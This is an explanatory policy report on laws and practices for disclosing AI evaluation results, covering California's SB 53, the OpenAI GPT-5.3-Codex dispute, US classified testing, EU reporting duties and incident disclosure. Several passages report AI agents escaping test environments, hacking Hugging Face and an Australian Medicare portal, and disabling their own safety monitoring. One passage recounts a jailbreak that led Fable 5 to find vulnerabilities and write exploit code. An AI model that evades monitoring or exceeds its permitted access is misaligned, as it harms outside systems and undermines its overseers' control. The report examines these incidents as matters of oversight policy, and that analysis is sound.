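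The resulting website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has 28 cards and lets visitors compare models and look for gaps in what developers report. The card for GPT-6 Astra rates the model 99 for capability and says that it excels at advanced mathematics but still leaves substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. Campsie and colleagues acknowledge that developers' tests and settings differ, so the models are harder to compare than the format suggests. The cards are therefore more reliable for seeing which tests a developer left out than for judging which of two models with similar scores is better.

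## Laws that require developers to publish evaluation results

American developers largely decided for themselves whether to publish a system card and what to put in it until California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The law limits that choice for the largest developers. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious predecessor to SB 53 that aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, and asked a group of experts for recommendations. The group reported in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers accountable. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*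 (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

### Who must publish what

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

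| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, due by the time of release | Website, a way to contact the company, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps taken under the safety framework |
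| Safety framework | Not required | Must publish and follow one, review it yearly, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days |
| False or misleading statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Also banned if they concern compliance with the framework |
| Civil penalty | None specified for these duties | Up to $1 million per violation |

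Every frontier developer must publish seven items, none of which is a test result. A company with $400 million in revenue could release a frontier model and comply without reporting any tests.

SB 53 requires large developers to report only on catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. SB 53 therefore doesn't require developers to publish results on bias, privacy or the accuracy of health advice. OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material would need no report because it isn't a general-purpose model.

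The duty is narrower still because the report has to summarize only the assessments that the developer conducts under its own framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require particular tests. Whether a developer breaks the law by leaving out results, as xAI did for AI research, therefore depends partly on what it committed to in its framework. A large developer must also disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments, but it may report that they took no part.

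A developer can put all this information in a system card or model card instead of writing a separate document. The law encourages developers to match the industry's best practices but doesn't require it. A summary could therefore comply while omitting most of the items on the STREAM checklist, such as elicitation methods, human comparison scores and the result that would have changed the developer's mind.

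SB 53 is stricter about timing. Google took three weeks to publish its Gemini 2.5 Pro card. For a model above the compute threshold, a delay like that would now break the law, unless the release was primarily for developing or evaluating the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, whether a model counts as frontier depends on the number of operations used to train it. Developers still have some discretion over updates. They must publish a new report when they "substantially" modify a frontier model, and large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is big enough.

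For the models it covers, SB 53 also reduces the uncertainty Dye identified about whether a company that publishes no result has one. A large developer must follow its published framework, so if it promises a test there and includes no result in its report, readers have good reason to ask what happened.

### Redactions and penalties

Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The requirement to describe redactions resembles METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which lets METR tell readers that evidence is missing. But the law requires only summaries, and a developer might argue that leaving details out of a summary is not redaction.

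The ban on misleading statements could cover some selective reporting. Suppose a developer tested a model's weapons knowledge ten times, got one reassuring result and nine alarming ones, and published only the reassuring one. The published figure would be accurate, but the Attorney General could argue that it misled readers about catastrophic risk. The developer would have a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

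Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers are legally required to publish the basic report, but the penalty section doesn't mention them.

Even a modest penalty can change a decision that was close. In the earlier economic example, publishing a score cost a developer the equivalent of 10 points, and developers withheld scores below 20. Suppose silence now carries an expected penalty of 6 points, after allowing for the chance that the state never sues. A developer at the threshold t is then indifferent when

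t − 10 = t/2 − 6, so t = 8.

An expected penalty of 10 or more would lead every developer to publish. But for a company with a dangerous result, publishing could delay a launch worth far more than $1 million. Bad publicity and the prospect of further regulation may do more than the fine to deter such a company from withholding the result.

### New York and Illinois

In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, compared the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier*. According to the report, all three address transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules.

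The state laws differ mainly in who checks the developer. Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent third party to audit AI developers' safety practices. No other US jurisdiction had such a requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). California's law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act therefore rely more on what developers publish about themselves. Dunne thinks the three states coordinated their laws intentionally. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

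An auditor with access to internal records can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework and whether the published summary matches the results. Readers can't confirm either from a system card alone. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a company whose framework is weak. The audit's value also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and Staufer and colleagues found that evaluators rarely disclose this.

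California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued later that month, presents both laws as additions to SB 53. The two laws could make outside reviews more trustworthy, but a separate rule would be needed to require developers to commission such reviews.

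### Models below the compute threshold

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a definition that excludes some models that advanced the frontier of what AI can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026).

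Such a statement might refer only to the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total, 8 × 10²⁵, is below the law's threshold of 10²⁶, so the law doesn't cover the model. If the developer later updates the model with another 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the total becomes 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the updated version is a frontier model.

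The law still doesn't seem to cover the Claude models under this broader count. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a clarification on X that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The post also quotes Anthropic as writing that many of the models used "considerably less" than the threshold.

A developer can train a small model on text from a larger one, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability at a lower cost. SB 53 doesn't specify whether any of the larger model's computing counts toward the small model's total.

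A company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer. A LessWrong user replying to backslashN guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceed 10²⁶ operations and that several Opus models do not. If that is right, Anthropic must publish a safety framework and follow it. But it must publish transparency reports only for its frontier models, so an Opus model below the threshold doesn't require one, however capable it is. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also seems not to cover such a model, because the law defines that risk in terms of frontier models. A company whose models all fall below the threshold has no duties under SB 53.

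The law also bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models. This protection could apply even when the company doesn't have to publish the model's test results.

Readers usually can't tell whether a system card is compulsory, because the transparency report doesn't have to state how much computing the developer used. Outside estimates are unreliable. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, and the LessWrong user who replied to backslashN had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has published long system cards anyway, so the computing threshold may have made little difference to its readers so far. It matters more for a developer that publishes only what the law requires.

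The gap will probably grow as training becomes more efficient. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods more than tripled efficiency, another developer could train an equally capable model below the 10²⁶ threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of the risk of missing smaller, efficiently trained models in July 2025, before Newsom signed the law.

### Ways to redraw the threshold

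SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. Among other things, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. A compute threshold is simple, and a company can estimate the computing it will need before it starts training. But the threshold is very hard for outsiders to verify, as the Claude models show. The Legislature would have to enact any changes the department recommends.

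One option is to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. When that figure came up in the debate over federal legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it could impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer competitors. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about one-hundredth of the computing used for leading models. Kaplan's figures suggest the gap is less than a factor of ten for many of them. SB 53 also has a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from its more demanding duties, so California could lower the compute threshold without requiring startups to publish risk assessments.

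A rule could instead use a measure of the model's ability. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed it to help developers decide when to slow down. Loss reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, but it ignores what the model learns from reinforcement learning, which SB 53's compute count includes. Benchmark scores would capture both, but a developer would have to test a model to find out whether it had to publish test results. The developer could also stay below the threshold by testing the model badly.

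California could also keep the current test for companies and require each large frontier developer to report on every general-purpose model it releases. The whistleblower provisions already cover models this way. Developers would then have to report on many minor versions, but the law could let one report cover several closely related models.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. This meant OpenAI was treating the model as capable enough to contribute to significant harm through hacking, especially if automated or used at scale.

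A High rating in cybersecurity can trigger safeguards against people who misuse the model, and others against the model itself, such as measures to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI's framework required the second kind of safeguard for a model rated High and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put it in place before release.

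OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had explained its intention in the safety report released with the model. According to that explanation, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has a High cybersecurity rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy and that the requirement therefore didn't apply.

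There were therefore two disagreements. One was about the rule:

| Reading of the framework | Condition for the extra safeguards | Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | High cybersecurity rating | Yes |
| OpenAI | High cybersecurity rating and long-range autonomy | Only if it had that autonomy |

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

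The other disagreement was about how autonomous the model was. OpenAI based its conclusion on the judgment of internal experts and on proxy evaluations, which test related abilities that it thought could stand in for long-range autonomy. It also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. This casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't disprove it, because a model can do well on those benchmarks and still lack the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

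The Midas Project made its case by comparing the published rating, framework and safety report, without leaked documents. Before 2026, the same comparison could have shown only that a company had broken a voluntary promise, but under SB 53 it could be the basis for a lawsuit. The published documents could not settle the second disagreement, which depended on how well the proxy evaluations measured autonomy and on discussions among OpenAI's experts.

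If the Attorney General took up the case, OpenAI could raise the good-faith defense against a claim that it made misleading statements, but not against a claim that it failed to follow its framework, although an honest mistake might lead to a smaller penalty. A court might also have to decide whether OpenAI's explanation clarified the framework or changed it. A material change would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

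The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. There seems to be no public ruling on the dispute, so it is unclear how precisely a developer must word its framework or how strictly the state will enforce that wording.

### Disclosure without required safeguards

SB 53 requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework, including the safeguards described there, and the state can fine it for failing to do so. Critics object that the law requires disclosure without requiring developers to make their models safer. They are partly right, because the law doesn't require any particular safeguard or maximum level of risk. A developer could set its capability thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law asks companies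 to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Legally requiring developers to follow their own published frameworks could discourage strong promises. A company can break the law by failing to apply a specific safeguard at the test score it named, but it is harder to show that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate measures." The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute showed developers that outsiders would compare their frameworks with their releases word by word. Some may respond by testing more carefully, and others by writing vaguer frameworks.

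Brookings also notes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. Codifying these practices still has some value because companies can abandon voluntary disclosures, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that several had. Large developers can no longer legally stop disclosing results on catastrophic risk from covered models.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defense of SB 53. According to the paper, lawmakers who regulate early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Because companies know the most about their models, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose their reasons. Public bodies check the companies'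 claims, and lawmakers learn which rules they need.

The uncertainty about how to test models, which NIST and Cotra described, supports this argument. A state that required a particular test could choose a bad one and then struggle to replace it. But the uncertainty also weakens the argument, because lawmakers can't easily compare companies' summaries without common tests.

California could require each report to list every assessment the developer completed, identify the model version it tested and state whether the model exceeded the compute threshold. Developers already know these facts, so reporting them doesn't depend on settled science. The list would help readers spot missing results without forcing the state to decide which test is best.

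In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that SB 53 is not enough and that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that could fully automate AI research. They also identify questions the state must still settle, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. After working on the report, one writer moved to Anthropic, another moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and a member of the advisory group joined OpenAI. These moves may be relevant to readers, especially since the report defends an approach that leaves much to companies' discretion.

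### Whether the law has produced evidence for new rules

California's leaders moved toward stricter rules within a year. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. Under the recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

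This looks like the sequence *Trust but Verify* describes, in which firmer rules follow disclosure. But it's hard to tell how much SB 53 contributed. The governor's announcement cites dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In one, OpenAI agents hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, it was unclear whether SB 53 required companies to report any of these incidents to the state (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). Companies may have disclosed them for other reasons.

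The uncertainty comes from the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it substantially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

In December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, that would lower the law's threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Large developers must publish results on catastrophic risk, so the change could widen what a transparency report has to cover. For example, a developer might have to report on whether its model could carry out a cyberattack that killed a single hospital patient. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, supports amending the law and wants it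 to cover more companies.

To measure the law's effect on published results more directly, researchers could check whether developers' reports improved more after January 2026 for models above the compute threshold than for models below it. They would first need to know how much compute each model used, which developers don't have to disclose.

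## Evaluation results that governments see and the public does not

SB 53 requires developers to publish some information about their tests. In 2026, the US federal government and the European Union gained new ways to see test results, or to run tests, without publishing the results. Officials with this access can learn much more about a model than any reader of its system card. Everyone else has to rely on what the officials and the developer choose to share.

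### Classified tests under the June order

On June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reproduces the order with comments by the center's researchers. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for publishing them.

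The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft of the order set this period at 90 days. Developers and officials together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early to strengthen their defenses. The final order says it does not authorize a mandatory license for releasing models.

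James Sanders, one of the CNAS researchers, called the classified process unusual. Evaluators often keep their questions secret, but they routinely publish results and methods, even for hacking tests. Officials have to decide whether the threshold should rise over time, so that it covers only the most advanced models, or stay fixed and cover a growing share of all models. Sanders thought the secrecy gave officials more leeway in that decision and required the public to trust them more. He also noted that the order covers hacking but not biological risks, and applies only to models that a company plans to release externally.

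When the government publishes nothing about a new AI model, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA found it below the threshold, found it above the threshold and agreed on terms with the developer, or never saw it. In Dye's model, outsiders face the same uncertainty about companies that disclose nothing.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

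According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on June 30, reporting that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. Using this method, they got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

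Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

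The comparison is relevant because a jailbreak matters less if it unlocks only what weaker models already offer. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its post doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities or the number of attempts each model had. The results also can't show whether a determined attacker could have used a similar technique to unlock something worse. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests without the Amazon report.

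Much of what the public knows about the government's own tests comes from Anthropic as well. The company wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It is unclear why the Commerce Department had restricted a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated so highly. The testers may have reached that view only after the restriction, or other officials may have weighed the evidence differently. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls after reviewing national security concerns. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

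The dispute was hard to settle partly because developers and governments have no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

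By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale would let a government state what it had found and how serious it was without publishing the technique, though the finding would still need evidence.

### Whether the arrangement is voluntary

On June 26, two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

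Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government sets the standard, influences who gets early access, and has shown that it can force a model off the market. In this view, a developer that has watched a competitor lose its two newest models isn't free to refuse a request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written by people with different politics, also described the order as a preapproval system in practice.

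The administration disputes this. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise says the order expands voluntary oversight without establishing formal licensing. The law helps explain why the oversight is voluntary. Just Security argues that the administration could not have lawfully created a mandatory system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Export controls gave the administration a separate power, which it used on Anthropic.

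If officials review a model and let it launch, customers may assume that it passed a test, even though nobody has published the test, the result or the passing score. The official's denial is a good reason for readers not to treat a launch as a government endorsement.

Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects evaluators in other countries, such as UK AISI, which also tests American models before release.

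### What the records request produced

Axios reported that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see federal records, with some exemptions. On September 1 the group sued four government bodies to enforce the request. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says that frontier models should undergo rigorous safety tests, but that the public also needs to know how the government decides which ones to approve.

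Protect Democracy received the first response to its request within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages that officials had redacted almost completely, leaving little beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, its legal basis, the identity of the trusted partners, and the terms for joining a government clearinghouse on software flaws.

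On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director answered that it was withholding every relevant record in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government had to supply an index of what it withheld, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarized:

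| Withheld record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

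The public learned from the index that the framework is seven pages long and that officials were already clearing partners for early access on June 25, the day before OpenAI announced its limited release and five weeks before the date on the framework. The index doesn't list any document setting out the clearinghouse's terms.

Protect Democracy asked for the rules, not for test results, so the refusal doesn't show how the government would answer a request for a particular model's scores. But without the threshold, outsiders who learned that a model had scored 70 on the classified benchmark would still not know whether the NSA considered that dangerous.

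### What developers must tell the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined and must show compliance by other means.

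A developer that signed the code writes a model report for each covered model and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model reaches the EU market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets much less:

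| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Methods, results and uncertainty, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | A high-level description |
| Decision to release | A detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | Nothing specific |
| Safeguards | A description of each safeguard and its limits | A high-level description |
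| Outside testing | Available reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part | Nothing specific |

A developer has to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. A model that is at least as safe as one already assessed may not need a public summary.

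The private report includes several things that auditors found missing from public documents, such as example questions and a statement of what would make the findings out of date. Five examples are enough to show an official what kind of task a test contained but far too few to check a score, though the AI Office can ask for more.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a violation. The Commission can also impose these fines on developers that give it misleading information or refuse it access to a model. It must protect trade secrets in what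 it receives, so readers of a model report may never learn that an official found a mistake in it unless the Commission acts publicly.

The main difference from the American arrangement is that the EU's rules are public. Anyone can read what a developer must give the AI Office, even if they can't see what it sent.

### What happened when developers disclosed incidents

Along with test results, failures during testing or real work provide evidence about a model. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so readers learned of them months later. Readers can't tell from the number of cases whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than a competitor's, because a company that looks harder or publishes more will have a longer list.

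In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4 Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are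 right, officials may have the least power over a model before its release, when its developer also knows the least about it.

### Whether the consequences discourage disclosure

A company deciding whether to report an incident has to compare the consequences of reporting it with those of getting caught hiding it. Suppose the company loses 10 points from bad publicity, 10 from an investigation, and 20 from public anger at a cover-up. It hides the incident if the chance of discovery is lower than the loss from reporting divided by the loss from getting caught.

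| Situation | Cost of reporting | Cost of getting caught | Company hides the incident if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Officials investigate every incident they learn of | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| The same, with a fine of 20 for failing to report | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| The same fine, but no investigation after a prompt report | 10 | 60 | 17% |

In this example, investigations alone give companies more reason to hide incidents, and a duty to report cancels that effect. Leniency for companies that report promptly improves disclosure further, though officials would then learn less about the incidents themselves.

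The chance of discovery matters most in a company's decision to report an incident. The operator of a hacked portal may notice the intrusion on its own. But ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that on October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering these cases. If that chance were 5%, a company that considered only the harm to itself would come forward only if getting caught were 20 times as harmful as reporting. A duty to report such incidents therefore needs to be backed by inspections or protected whistleblowers.

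OpenAI published those two cases after the Commission had begun asking questions, so official attention did not stop it from disclosing them. This is weak evidence about future disclosures, because the Commission's formal investigations had not begun when Bloomberg reported the plan, and nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they have not disclosed. The investigations also concern how the companies contained their agents, and reporting would lose much of its purpose if a regulator ignored a hack because the company had disclosed it.

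A duty to report also specifies who must be told and how soon. Under the EU code, a developer must tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Such a rule would have shortened Australia's wait only if it required a report to the affected country, since the AI Office has no general duty to warn governments outside the EU. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for US law and policy at the legal research group LawAI, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases, and more information about how companies use models internally.

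### The case for confidentiality

Some secrecy protects the public. A full account of the Amazon technique could have helped attackers before Anthropic blocked it, and a list of the flaws a model found in real software would be dangerous until someone had fixed them. Publishing a classified benchmark could spoil it, and publishing even the threshold could tempt a developer to slightly understate its model's capabilities.

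Companies also have legitimate secrets. The US government said it had drawn the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. A developer that expected officials to publish everything might give them only what the law required. By contrast, METR saw more of Anthropic's evidence under an agreement that let the company redact the published assessment.

Aviation offers the best-known example of confidentiality making reports franker. NASA has collected reports of safety problems from pilots and others since 1976. It removes identifying details and publishes the lessons, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Removing names hides individual pilots because thousands of them file reports, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had the incident.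 The US testing framework also doesn't require the lessons to be published, as NASA's program does.

### The case for publication

Officials can misread test results. In June, Anthropic could challenge the government's reading of the jailbreak because it had seen the Amazon report and could run the same tasks on other models. Independent researchers had neither the report nor the technique, so they couldn't tell whether the government had overreacted or Anthropic was playing down a real weakness. CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2, by contrast, included enough detail for critics to dispute its methods and rerun some of its tests.

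Publication also lets the public hold officials to account for how they use test results. The Center for American Progress warns of hypothetical abuses in which a president secretly names one political party a trusted partner before an election and refuses the other, or holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Secrecy makes such abuses hard to rule out, because showing that the government treated two companies alike would require the threshold and both results. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the Protect Democracy case, told Marcus that secrecy also invites "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

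Most of the arguments for confidentiality concern test questions, attack methods and customer names, and apply less well to the rules. A government could publish which abilities it tests, who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal, without giving an attacker anything useful. Once any flaws were fixed, it could also publish a list of the models it has tested, with a one-line result for each. The Office of the National Cyber Director, however, told Protect Democracy that it could not release any part of its own seven-page framework separately.

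Both Anthropic and its critics want Congress to settle how the government may restrict AI models. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A duty to disclose the reasons for a restriction would have given the public an official account of the June tests to compare with Anthropic's.

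### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

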